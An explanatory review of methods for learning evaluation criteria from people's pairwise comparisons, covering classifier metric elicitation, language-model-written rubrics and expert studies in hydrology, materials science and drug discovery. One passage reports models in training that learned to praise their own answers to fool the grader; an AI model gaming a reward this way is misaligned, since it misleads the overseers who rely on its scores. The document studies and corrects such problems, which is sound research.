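The theory allows for wrong answers only when the two classifiers' scores differ by less than some margin. The resulting error in the weights grows with the square root of that margin, so halving the error requires a margin four times smaller. This happens because the doctor's preference is almost flat near its peak, where quite different angles give nearly equal scores. The flatness also makes the error fairly harmless, at least for choosing a classifier. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022),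 a thesis that includes a small user study, finds some support for this account of mistakes in questions that paired similar confusion matrices.

A mistake on an easy pair can do far more damage. Suppose that in the first round the doctor rightly prefers the classifier at 22.5° to the one at 0°, which raises the alarm for everyone, but then accidentally clicks on 45° instead of 22.5°. The search keeps the range from 22.5° to 67.5°, which excludes the true angle. Even if every later answer is correct, the search ends near 22.5° and gives a ratio of 2.4 instead of seven. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers would let the later ones partly outweigh the mistake. Repeating the early questions would add little work and help guard against such mistakes, since those answers eliminate the largest parts of the range.

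### More classes, fairness and cautious answers

A diagnosis often has more than two possible outcomes. *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation*, another 2019 paper by the same four researchers, gives two methods for this case. If only the share of correct answers in each class matters, the search runs once for each class after the first, using classifiers that predict only that class and the first one. With ten classes and eight halvings per search, that takes 9 × 32 = 288 comparisons. If each type of confusion has its own weight, ten classes have 90 weights and therefore 89 angles. The search adjusts one angle at a time, cycling through them until the weights settle. A busy specialist is unlikely to answer that many comparisons, though a computer can easily simulate the answers.

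*Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends the formula to include differences between groups of people. It uses comparisons to recover the weights on the rates of correct predictions, the weights on gaps in those rates between groups, and the trade-off between overall performance and fairness. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) goes beyond linear formulas, and *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) includes separate terms for costs and rewards alongside the accuracy on each class.

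Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, use a related method for classifiers that may give several labels when unsure. They estimate how much a user values a correct but vague answer. Suppose one classifier always gives a single label and is right in 80 cases out of 100. A more cautious one gives the right single label in 65 cases and a pair containing the right label in another 20. The two tie if a correct pair is worth three quarters of a correct single label. A user who prefers the cautious classifier must value correct pairs more highly than that, so one comparison narrows the range of possible values. Metric elicitation could also use one comparison per halving if the formula were certain to be linear, but the four-comparison version works for some other formulas too.

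Lopes de Souza and colleagues show users actual cases rather than tables of proportions, which non-specialists may struggle to compare. In tests on six datasets, each comparison needed between 4 and 12 cases. The tests used a simulated user, so it is still unclear whether real people would judge the balance of errors or react to the particular cases on the screen.

### Tests with people

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) ran the two-class search with ten people aged 25 to 28, who reported at most some knowledge of healthcare. They compared cancer classifiers using flow charts and bar charts of results for 100 patients. The search stopped when the range for the weight on true negatives was narrower than 0.05, which takes five halvings.

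All ten gave more weight to finding cancers than to clearing healthy patients, but the ratio ranged from 1.8 to 31. The highest figure, which two people shared, is very uncertain because their final range for the weight was about 0.016 to 0.047, which allows a ratio anywhere from 20 to 63.

Each participant then answered 15 more questions about random pairs. The recovered formula predicted 73% to 100% of each person's answers, and more than 85% for nine of the ten participants. Ali and colleagues had no baseline, and a rough rule such as "missing a cancer is five times as bad" might have done nearly as well, because many random pairs are easy to judge. The interviews afterwards are better evidence for the method. Everyone knew which error was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse, and participants found comparing classifiers easier than naming a number.

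No published study appears to have run the search with practising doctors or other specialists. The bowel-screening experiment included healthcare professionals, which suggests they can answer questions of this type, but it used a different method.

### Weights from comparisons that already exist

Metric elicitation requires building classifiers with chosen error rates for the expert to compare, which is easy when moving a threshold is enough. A hydrologist cannot obtain forecasts with arbitrary combinations of errors, and may only have comparisons that colleagues made for another purpose. The analyst then has to estimate the weights from those comparisons. If the forecast with the lower overall error also had the lower peak error in every pair, no method could separate the two weights.

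*A Mathematical Programming-Based Approach to Determining Objective Functions* (Yoshizumi, 2015) tries to learn more from each existing comparison by recording whether an expert found one item "similar to", "better than" or "far better than" another. Suppose a hydrologist calls a forecast "better" when its overall error is two units lower, and "far better" when its peak error is two units lower, all else equal. The choices alone show only that both weights are positive. The labels also show that the second improvement is worth more than the first, so peak error must have the larger weight. This requires no assumption about how much more "far better" means than "better".

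Each statement becomes a linear inequality. For a "better" pair, the difference in score must lie between a lower and an upper boundary, and for a "far better" pair, it must exceed the upper boundary. Experts use these words differently, so each expert has their own boundaries. Answers may contradict each other, so each inequality also includes an error term. A standard linear program finds the weights and boundaries that minimize the total error.

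Yoshizumi tested the method on three simulated experts who used five degrees of difference and shared ten equal weights. With 500 comparisons, the estimated weights were off by 1.76% on average, compared with 5.20% for a simpler method that assumed equal steps between degrees and the same boundaries for everyone. With 50 comparisons, the simpler method was more accurate because the new one had to estimate 12 boundaries from very little data.

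The simulated experts were also implausibly consistent. The random error in their judgements was about a thirty-sixth of the typical difference between two items, whereas the Novartis chemists often contradicted their own earlier answers. The test shows that the extra words carry useful information when experts use them consistently, which real experts may not do.

### When the formula is wrong

All these methods assume that the expert's criterion fits the formula. Suppose instead that a clinic can follow up only 100 alarms a week, and that the doctor's opinion of a classifier drops sharply if it raises more. Hiranandani and colleagues show that the search for a linear metric works for many non-linear criteria with a single peak, so it may still find the doctor's favourite classifier. But the weights it reports would describe the doctor's trade-off only around that classifier. They would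 partly reflect the clinic's capacity, and would mislead anyone who used them after the clinic hired more staff.

People seem to use such limits. *Learning What Evaluators Value* cites interviews by Keswani and colleagues (2025) about who should receive a kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. It also cites a survey by Jones and colleagues (2025), which found that of 83 papers that needed to check whether a linear model was suitable, only 15 did so directly.

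Kitch and Shah learn from ratings on separate criteria and an overall score, not from pairwise comparisons. Their worst-case result, an error within a constant factor of random guessing, applies to plain weighted sums, additive models (which apply a nonlinear transformation to each criterion's score before adding the results), and models that multiply criteria together.

The proof only guarantees a worst-case mean squared error of at least 1/18,432 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.7% of the scale. The true worst case may be larger. The result shows that collecting more data cannot remove the error, but it does not show that the error will matter in practice.

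A more practical danger is that a wrong formula can give misleading weights. For example, an evaluator might give a river forecast a 1 if both the height and the timing of the flood are right and a 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. Among six forecasts scored this way, four got only the height right, one got only the timing right, and one got both right. The weighted sum that best fits these scores gives height a weight of 0.11 and timing a weight of 0.44. Timing appears four times as important only because four times as many forecasts got only the height right as got only the timing right. Kitch and Shah prove that such an imbalance can even reverse which of two criteria appears more important.

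Their alternative assumes only that a better rating never lowers the overall score. It uses held-out data to set how strongly the penalty pulls the learned function towards a weighted sum. If the evaluator does use a weighted sum, the method is almost as accurate as linear regression. If not, its error still shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but the guaranteed rate is slow, and halving the error at that rate takes roughly eight times as much data with three criteria and 64 times as much with six.

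In simulations where the lowest weighted criterion decided the score, linear regression had 1.2 times the new method's error with 50 examples and more than 13 times with 1,000.

Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers rate a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and its overall merit from 0 to 10. Of the models they tried, the one with no pull towards a weighted sum had the smallest error on held-out data, and the fully linear model had the largest. One more point on a criterion raised the overall score by about 0.4 if the other ratings were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 if they were 3 or 4, a difference that a single weight for each criterion would hide.

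### What a formula can express

Weights are easy to understand and discuss. In the study by Ali and colleagues, one participant considered a missed cancer twice as bad as a false alarm, and another considered it 31 times as bad. Seeing these weights, the two could discuss why they differ. Weights can also be reused. If the disease becomes rarer, a doctor who considers a missed cancer seven times as bad as a false alarm should still raise the alarm at a risk of 12.5%, provided that the risk estimates remain accurate. The monotone function from the peer-review study has no weights, so it is harder to interpret, but it can also be applied to new cases. Kitch and Shah used it to find reviewers whose overall score did not match their own ratings. In a simplified model of the conference, replacing each overall score with the function's prediction changed 16% of accept-or-reject decisions.

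Some of those reviewers may have had good reasons that the three criteria left out, and a formula can't account for a quantity that isn't among its inputs. The participants in the bowel-screening experiment accepted 2,250 extra false alarms for one more cancer found, but only six for one more polyp, a growth that may later become cancerous. A confusion matrix that counts both as "missed cases" would give them the same weight, which would be wrong for both. An analyst who knows about the distinction can add a class for polyps, but nobody could tell from the comparisons alone that the class was missing.

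Hotel reviews suggest how much a set of criteria can leave out. When Kitch and Shah predicted overall scores on Tripadvisor from six ratings, such as cleanliness and location, their method cut the avoidable part of linear regression's error by 54% to 69%, but the total error by only 8% to 12%. In the 2019 reviews, about 94% of the remaining error could not be removed by any function of the six ratings that never penalises a better rating. Some of it comes from differences between guests and from chance, and some probably comes from things that guests cared about but the ratings did not cover.

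## Turning comparisons into written criteria

The hotel ratings left out things that guests cared about, and changing the weights could not account for them. Someone first has to identify the missing criteria and write them down, and language models can now produce a first draft. A researcher shows the model a preferred item and a rejected one, asks for rules that would explain the choice, and keeps those that reproduce people's choices.

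*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) sets out an early version of this method for comparisons of chatbot answers. A language model reads one pair at a time and proposes several rules, such as "select the more polite output". Many of the rules overlap, so an algorithm groups similar ones and keeps one from each group at random. The model then applies each remaining rule to every pair and records whether the rule favours one answer, favours the other or does not apply. Findeis and colleagues drop rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. They rank the rest by the number of human choices each rule matches minus the number it contradicts. The top few become the rubric, which the paper calls a constitution.

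Suppose a hydrologist has compared 40 pairs of river forecasts. The rule "choose the forecast that contains a flood" applies to 20 pairs and matches the hydrologist's choice on 17, for a net score of 14. The rule "choose the forecast with the lower total flow" applies to all 40 pairs but matches on only 22, for a net score of 4. A rule about forecasts with two floods matches on both pairs it applies to, but two pairs are only 5% of the total, which is below the 10% limit.

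When Findeis and colleagues removed the testing and filtering steps, the rubrics became worse at reproducing choices on every dataset they tried. Even with these steps, weak rules can get through. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) points out that the rule kept from a group may be too specific to represent the others, and changes the instructions so that the model proposes more general rules from the start.

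### OpenRubrics step by step

A poem and a computer program need different criteria, so many newer systems write a separate rubric for each request. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write such rubrics and another to apply them.

The method starts with a large collection of requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Many of the labels come from models or programs rather than people. In one source, a language model had scored the answers, and the team used the highest scorer as the preferred answer and the lowest as the rejected one. For science and medical questions, two reward models picked the best and worst answers. For requests with checkable instructions, a program marked an answer as preferred if it followed all of them.

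A language model then reads the request, the answers and the labels, and writes a rubric. Some of its criteria are "hard rules" taken from the request, such as a length limit. Others are "principles", which describe broader qualities of a good answer, such as a consistent tone. Including the rejected answer helps the model find qualities that distinguish it from the preferred one, rather than qualities that both share.

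Next, the same model judges the pair again, with the rubric but without the label. The team keeps the example only if the model picks the preferred answer. When a request has several ranked answers, the model must get at least half of the possible pairs right, and the team keeps only the pairs it judged correctly.

This check is easy to pass. With a single pair, a useless rubric would pass about half the time by chance, and more often if the model would have picked the preferred answer without the rubric. The model also had the label when it wrote the rubric, so it could include a detail that merely happens to favour the preferred answer.

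Finally, the team trains two copies of a small language model on the examples that passed. One copy learns to write a rubric from the request alone, and the other learns to choose between two answers using the rubric. In one test case, a user asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two competing judges chose the longer answer, which broke the limit. The OpenRubrics judge had eight criteria, including the limit as a hard rule, and chose the shorter answer.

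Across ten tests, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 70.1. The best other judge of similar size averaged 61.7, and the same base model without the extra training averaged 57.7 when it wrote and applied its own rubrics. The lead over the best competitor was large on some tests of explicit instructions, such as PPE-IFEval (67.0 against 55.2), but small on HelpSteer3, a collection of general human preferences (67.0 against 65.2). Rubrics seem to help most when a request contains requirements that a rule can restate. The gain over the base model comes from both better rubrics and a better-trained judge, so it does not show how much the rubrics contributed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry over biases from the models and datasets, especially on subjective or cultural matters.

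Other systems vary the same steps. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) draws criteria from individual pairs and compresses them into a small general set. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the judge to maximise the share of recorded preferences that the judge predicts correctly. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which works on images, generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, rewrites those that fail to reproduce the label, discards those that keep failing and merges the rest into one. With the merged rubric, three existing models agreed with human choices 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more often, and the smallest model made the largest single gain. The paper calls the check against the label only "a weak safeguard" against the model reinforcing its own errors.

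### New criteria during training

A rubric written in advance cannot cover every fault a model will develop while training on it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites models that learned to praise their own answers, for example by calling their advice the most relevant. This self-praise often fooled the grader. The paper's method, OnlineRubrics, adds new criteria during training.

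One method starts with a rubric for each request, which people wrote in the main experiments. At each training step, the system takes eight answers from the model in training and eight from a control, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step. Another language model compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain after the system removes duplicates. A grader then scores the answers against the old and new criteria together, and that score becomes the training reward.

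A rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide might give full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, even if the answer adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Comparing that answer with a more focused one can reveal the problem and prompt a criterion against padding.

No person labels these pairs, so the language model that adds criteria to the rubric also has to judge which differences are improvements. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in a training step is limited by the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Their proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are correct, so it doesn't limit the error caused by adding incorrect ones.

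The largest reported gain over training on the human-written rubrics alone was on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. The trained model's win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. Criteria drawn from single answers raised it only to 48.1%, which supports the use of comparisons. But much of the gain may come from longer answers, because the length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with fixed answers, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four more correct answers.

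### A judge for drug hypotheses

A written criterion can also take the form of instructions to a judge. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language models, also called Robin, that searches the scientific literature for existing drugs that might treat a given disease. For dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, the system proposed 30 candidates and wrote a report on each. The order of the list matters because laboratory tests are slow, and the team chose the top five for its first experiments.

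To produce that order, domain experts compared pairs of Robin's hypotheses. The team gave their choices to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, which wrote a prompt intended to make a judge follow the experts' preferences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then used the prompt to judge every pair of hypotheses when there were 25 or fewer hypotheses, and 300 random pairs when there were more. A Bradley–Terry fit turned the results into a ranking.

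On average, 7.25 of the judge's top 10 hypotheses were also in the experts' top 10, compared with the 3.3 expected from two random selections of 10 from 30. This is good agreement, but it does not show how much the experts' choices contributed to it. A capable model simply told to pick the more promising drug might have done nearly as well.

When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. The judge's higher consistency is not evidence of better judgement, since a judge that always chose the longer report would be perfectly consistent. The experts' consistency was only 11 points above the 50% expected from random choices, so rules inferred from their choices could easily include patterns that another round of comparisons would not repeat.

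### Learning weights for several judges

Some sensible criteria matter more than others. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) learns how much weight to give each criterion from people's choices between images. It runs a logistic regression with a penalty that favours a short list of criteria, and keeps those that best separate preferred from rejected images.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos et al., 2025) combines ten language-model judges, each with its own rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. A learned function takes the ten scores and predicts one overall rating. On 2,000 answers, a small neural network reached an R-squared of 0.578, compared with 0.498 for a plain average of the judges and 0.353 for the best single judge. An additive model, which shows how each judge's score affects the result, did almost as well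 at 0.575. Simple linear rescaling gave 0.544, so most of the improvement did not require learning which qualities matter.

The learned combinations were also more robust. Distorting the judges' scores, for instance by making them too generous, lowered the R-squared of the plain average by up to 40%, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable.

A language model produced the overall ratings by playing 14 people, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The results therefore show that the method can recover preferences from judges' scores, but not what real people value. Truthfulness and following instructions ranked among the most important qualities, and harmlessness among the least. But Sprejer and colleagues measured importance by statistical significance, which shows how confident one can be that a judge has any effect, not how large the effect is.

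### How well current rubrics agree with people

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. They chose hard cases, such as pairs in which the rejected answer is at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Ordinary judges and reward models mostly scored between 40% and 50%, no better than guessing. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%.

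Experts also wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with these rubrics than with model-written ones. The judges could evidently apply good criteria, so the main problem was finding them. Models tend to restate explicit instructions and miss unstated requirements. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

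More elaborate ways of writing rubrics have so far helped only a little on these pairs. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) replaces human preferences with the assumption that a strong language model's answers are usually better than a weak one's. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate the two models' answers. It then looks for gaps, partly by writing bad answers that the rubric might fail to catch, and removes criteria that favour the weak model or that an evasive answer could meet.

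Rubricon matched human judgements on 59.8% of the RubricBench pairs, against 57.5% for OpenRubrics. Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also favours Rubricon, which used a much larger model and was given example answers, while OpenRubrics was given only the request. Both figures exclude pairs where the rubric scored the two answers nearly the same.

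Tkachenko and colleagues also scored answers from eight models that were not used to build the rubrics, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with rubrics written by experts in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.428, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The best competing method reached 0.393. A generated rubric therefore captures part of an expert's standard, but it can still rank many answers differently.

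### Whether a rubric explains the choices

A rubric can predict choices without being the reason for them. Findeis and colleagues looked for biases in 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. One rule they tested was to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97% of the pairs and matched 57% of the choices among them. Few users would give that as their reason. Those who chose the longer answer may have wanted more detail, which usually takes more words. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need pairs that differ in length but not in detail, or the reverse. Findeis and colleagues state that their method does not show which rules annotators actually used.

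Language models can also easily justify either choice. *C2* (2026) had two models write rubrics for 5,000 preference pairs. For 4,903 of the pairs, one model produced both a rubric that helped a judge find the preferred answer and one that misled it. The other model did so for 4,648. A plausible rubric is therefore weak evidence of why someone made a choice. Discarding rubrics that contradict the label does not change this, because the same filter would have kept a plausible rubric for the opposite choice if the label had been reversed.

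Several rubrics can also fit the same choices. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had two language models infer rules from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences in conversations with chatbots. One list included showing an understanding of the user's concern and considering personal relationships. The other included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. On new pairs, the first list reproduced 65.7% of choices and the second 66.0%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either list. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by picking whichever explanation makes a group of people look bad.

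With hundreds of candidate rules to choose from, some will match the choices in a couple of training pairs by luck. In one of Clifford and colleagues' runs, the selected rules were right on average 88% of the time when they applied to the training pairs, but only 59% of the time on new pairs. Half of them applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs.

A list of rules is also incomplete without a way to combine them. Suppose a rubric for river forecasts covers peak height, timing and total volume. One forecast gets only the height right, and another gets only the timing and volume right. A judge who counts criteria prefers the second, but a judge who puts height first prefers the first. Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters by having a language model apply the same rules in two ways. The model either read the whole list and made an overall choice, or applied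 each rule separately and the majority decided. The two methods chose the same answer for only 73% of pairs.

The overall choices matched people's 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the vote. But a model reading the whole list can ignore a bad rule or fill a gap with its own preferences, so part of its accuracy may not come from the rubric. Different models also interpret the same rule differently. When two models agreed that a rule applied, they agreed 72% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with about 80% for one model asked twice.

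On ordinary data, it is hard to tell what a rubric adds to the judging model's own preferences. When Findeis and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 65 new pairs of chatbot answers, it agreed with people about as well without a rubric as with one. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels, so that the "preferred" answer was the one people had rejected. Without a rubric, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With rubrics inferred from other reversed pairs, it matched 66%, so the rubrics must have contained information about the labels. With the same rubrics, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance, apparently because it kept following its own preferences.

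Researchers can check inferred rules directly only when they know the true ones. Findeis and colleagues created small datasets from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and green to blue, and the inferred rules were often close to the real ones. Experts' criteria are rarely so simple, and nobody has a list of them to check against.

### Reading and correcting a rubric

Experts can read a rubric and correct it, whether or not it describes how they made their choices. An annotator who sees a rule favouring long-winded answers can delete it. The chemists at Novartis could not see or delete a preference encoded in the weights of a neural network. Experts can also adopt a rule as a standard for future work even if it played no part in their earlier choices.

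After experts correct a rubric, agreement with their original choices can no longer be the only measure of its success. If length influenced those choices, deleting a rule about length will probably lower agreement, which may be what the experts want. To test the corrected rubric, they could make new comparisons with it in front of them, or review the cases where applying it gives a different result from their earlier choice.

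Those disagreements can also help reveal missing criteria, which are harder to spot than bad ones. A reviewer can approve every line of a rubric for walking tours without noticing that it never mentions rest breaks. The 27-point gain from human-written rubrics in RubricBench suggests that such omissions can matter a lot. Tkachenko and colleagues, whose system needs no human input, still recommend that experts always review and improve its rubrics.

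If a model will apply the rules, experts need to see its verdicts on individual items as well as the text, because the model may interpret a rule differently from the expert who approved it. A majority vote among the rules makes this easier, since experts can trace each decision to the rules that produced it. Clifford and colleagues found that the vote can be transparent in this way with little loss of accuracy. They discarded weak rules early and had a model rewrite borderline ones using examples of where those rules had succeeded and failed. With the improved rules, the vote matched 64.6% of people's choices, against 65.5% when a model was given the whole list and chose directly.

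## Whether experts' choices contain more than existing metrics

A week of chemists comparing molecules costs far more than calculating a fixed metric for all of them. Learning a criterion from people is therefore worthwhile only if their choices contain something useful that existing metrics lack. The case that they do rests on four premises:

1. Experts rank some results differently from the metric.
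2. The differences are more than noise, because the experts share a criterion that departs from the metric.
3. No set of existing metrics, taken together, captures that criterion.
4. What the experts see matters for the purpose that the results will serve.

If experts' choices differ from a metric only by chance, a perfect fit to those choices would only recover the metric. If several existing metrics together predict the choices, researchers don't need to look for a hidden quality, though they still have to work out how to combine the metrics. Even a preference that every expert shares may be unrelated to whether a drug works.

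Three studies of trained annotators bear on these premises. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Metrics*, studied plots of river flow and concluded that existing metrics are enough. Okabe and colleagues, who used the flip channel to allow for mistaken labels, studied electronic band structures and concluded that a standard type of score misses part of what experts look for. Choung and colleagues concluded much the same from the Novartis chemists' choices between molecules. The studies differ most in what they compared people's choices with:

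| | River flow | Band structures | Drug molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 622 participants, two thirds from academia | 10 experts on a shared set of pairs | 35 chemists |
| Choices | 14,586 | 200 pairs, each judged by all 10 experts, and 3,504 other votes for fitting a score | More than 5,000, plus two pilot rounds |
| Existing metrics tested | 14, combined | 1 | Many, one at a time |

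### Where experts depart from a metric

Gauch and colleagues showed participants two years of observed flow on a river in the Great Lakes region, alongside simulations from two unnamed models. Participants could choose either simulation as the better match, or rate both as equally good or equally bad. The instructions switched the focus between overall flow, high flow and low flow after every five questions.

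Participants' choices broadly matched the metrics' ranking of the 13 models. A neural network won 86% of its comparisons, excluding ties, and had the highest median Kling–Gupta efficiency, a fixed metric that combines correlation with errors in the average flow and in its variability. The five models tuned to whole regions came last on both measures. The main exception was GR4J, which had the lowest efficiency of the seven models tuned river by river. Participants preferred it in 67% of its comparisons, more often than any other model except the neural network. This reversal is small, because the seven models' efficiencies ranged only from 0.74 to 0.79.

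Rankings of whole models average out most disagreements about individual plots. In an earlier survey, 150 hydrologists compared simulations of 40 periods of high or low flow, and the researchers checked the answers against 60 formulas. Even the best formulas rarely matched more than about 60% of the answers, and the best-matching formula varied between hydrologists. Gauch and colleagues accept the survey's conclusion that no single metric can replace expert judgement, but set out to test whether a set of metrics can.

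The band-structure study used one score. A band is a curve showing how an electron's energy in a crystal depends on its momentum. Where the curve is flat, electrons move slowly and interact more strongly, which can lead to magnetism or superconductivity. Bands matter most near the Fermi level, the energy up to which electrons fill the available states.

The bandwidth score uses only bands that stay within 0.2 electronvolts (eV) of the Fermi level along at least half of a standard path through the possible momenta. Each of these bands has a highest and a lowest energy on the part of the path where it is that close to the Fermi level, and the material's score is the smallest difference between the two. Materials with no qualifying band rank last, so a material whose only band near the Fermi level is perfectly flat along 45% of the path ranks below one whose band varies by 0.3 eV along 60% of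 it.

The majority of the ten experts chose the better-scoring material in 83% of the 193 pairs that had a winner by both vote and score. Disagreements occurred mainly when the two scores were close, and each extra 0.1 eV between them multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.5.

Choung and colleagues fitted their network to the chemists' choices and then correlated its scores with standard molecular properties, rather than comparing the choices directly with a metric's. The strongest correlation, no more than about 0.4 in absolute value, was with QED, the most widely used measure of how much a molecule resembles a drug. *Getting Inside the Mind of the Medicinal Chemist with Machine Learning* (Practical Cheminformatics blog, 2023) describes QED as a weighted combination of calculated properties and structural alerts, which are warning signs in a molecule's structure.

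That figure probably understates how closely the chemists' preferences track QED. The team had excluded molecules with a QED below 0.2 or above 0.9, and narrowing a property's range usually weakens its correlations. The learned score must also contain errors, since the network's AUROC was about 0.74, and these weaken correlations too.

People's judgements sometimes agree closely with a simple metric. Koch and Stisen (2017), in *Citizen science*, asked volunteers which of six altered maps of evaporation or land temperature looked most and least like the original. RMSE explained 81% to 86% of the variance in the volunteers' combined similarity scores, more than any of the metrics designed for comparing patterns. Combining about 20 answers to each question removed much of the noise. The task also suited RMSE, as Koch and Stisen point out, because the alterations removed detail without moving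 features.

### Telling a shared criterion from noise

Suppose two experts each oppose the bandwidth score on 20 of 100 pairs. If they share a criterion, they will tend to oppose it on the same pairs and will seldom contradict each other. If instead each follows the score but makes independent errors, they contradict each other whenever exactly one of them errs. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, this happens on a share of pairs equal to

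$$e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)$$

When both rates are 0.2, the formula gives 0.32, or 32 of the 100 pairs. Of the 45 possible pairings of ten experts, Okabe and colleagues found that 44 had fewer contradictions than the formula predicts.

However, the same result can arise without a shared criterion if some pairs are hard for everyone. Suppose all the experts agree with the score on 60 easy pairs and guess on the other 40. Each expert still opposes the score on about 20 pairs, but two experts contradict each other on only about half of the 40 hard pairs, which makes 20 contradictions instead of 32.

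To control for difficulty, Okabe and colleagues grouped the pairs by how far apart the two bandwidth scores were and applied the formula within each group. Contradictions were still 7.5 to 8.4 percentage points rarer than predicted, depending on the number of groups. But the score difference measures difficulty imperfectly. Even with ten groups, it explained only 23% of the variation between pairs in the share of votes that agreed with the score.

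The researchers therefore simulated experts who found the pairs hard but shared no criterion. For each pair, they kept the observed share of votes for the material with the better score, but raised any share below half to exactly half. They reasoned that difficulty can make experts choose at random, but cannot make most of them choose the material with the worse score. In 400 simulations, the gap between predicted and actual contradictions averaged 3.6 points and never reached the 7.5 points found with ten groups. But 4% to 9% of the simulations matched the count of 44 pairings out of 45, so that count is weak evidence on its own.

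The disagreement is clearest on six of the 200 pairs, where at least eight experts expressed a preference and at least 80% of those who did disagreed with the score. The simulations produced an average of 0.5 such pairs, and never more than four.

This is good evidence that the experts disagree with the score systematically, but not that they are right, because a misleading plot could make all ten misjudge a band in the same way.

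Mistaken clicks are also too rare to explain the disagreement. In the larger set of votes that Okabe and colleagues used to fit their learned score, 21% opposed the bandwidth score, but the estimated flip rate was only 5% (95% interval 0.8% to 9.2%). The estimation method seems accurate enough for this comparison, because when the team reversed 5% and 10% of a set of known labels, it estimated flip rates of 3.5% and 9.5%. The remaining 16 percentage points do not all reflect a shared criterion, though. The flip rate excludes close calls, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for, and these can go against the bandwidth score without a mistaken click.

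Okabe and colleagues also gave the same images and question to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, without mentioning the score. Among the pairs where most experts disagreed with the score, the model gave a stable answer on 27, and it chose the experts' material on 25 of those. Its choices hardly changed when they gave it only the band plots, without the crystal's composition or structure. These results make chance an even less likely explanation for the experts' disagreement with the score, but they also suggest that much of the experts' criterion is visible in the plot and may not depend on years of laboratory experience.

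The hydrologists' answers were much noisier. In a second phase of the river study, 32 people gave another 589 ratings, many of them for the same comparisons. On average, a rating matched another rating of the same comparison 43% of the time, and it matched the most common answer among the others 51% of the time. Having four possible answers lowers both figures, because two people who see no difference between the simulations can still disagree about whether both are good or both are bad.

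Even so, the answers were not random. Gauch and colleagues examined 2,507 sets of three models, all compared with each other on the same river, period and task. They counted both kinds of tie as one answer, so each set has 27 possible patterns of answers, 13 of them consistent. Random answers would be consistent 48% of the time, but the actual answers were consistent in 66% of sets. Participants were responding to something in the curves, but it could be exactly what the metrics measure.

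The same doubt applies to the chemists. Nine joined the first pilot round and 14 the second, and everyone in a round judged the same 200 pairs. Their agreement was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second on Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but covers more than two people. Together with the network's rise in AUROC from about 0.60 to 0.74, this shows that their choices contain a pattern that a network can learn. But chemists who all followed QED, with some random errors, could produce similar figures. The pilot data would allow the test that Okabe and colleagues used, with QED in place of the bandwidth score, to check whether chemists tend to choose against QED on the same pairs.

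### What several metrics can capture together

Gauch and colleagues tested whether a set of metrics is enough to predict participants' answers. They trained two programs on those answers. The first was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The only information it received about each simulation was 14 metrics, including RMSE, Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, Kling–Gupta efficiency, errors in the highest and lowest flows, and the average delay of the peaks. The second was a neural network that received the observed flow and both simulations as time series. Both programs also received the type of question (overall, high or low flow).

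All 14 metrics can be calculated from the curves, so the network had all the information the forest had and more. If participants consistently noticed some feature not covered by the metrics, the network could learn to use it and should predict their answers better. But the forest predicted 51% of answers correctly and the network 50%. Gauch and colleagues conclude that the metrics already contain the information behind participants' consistent preferences.

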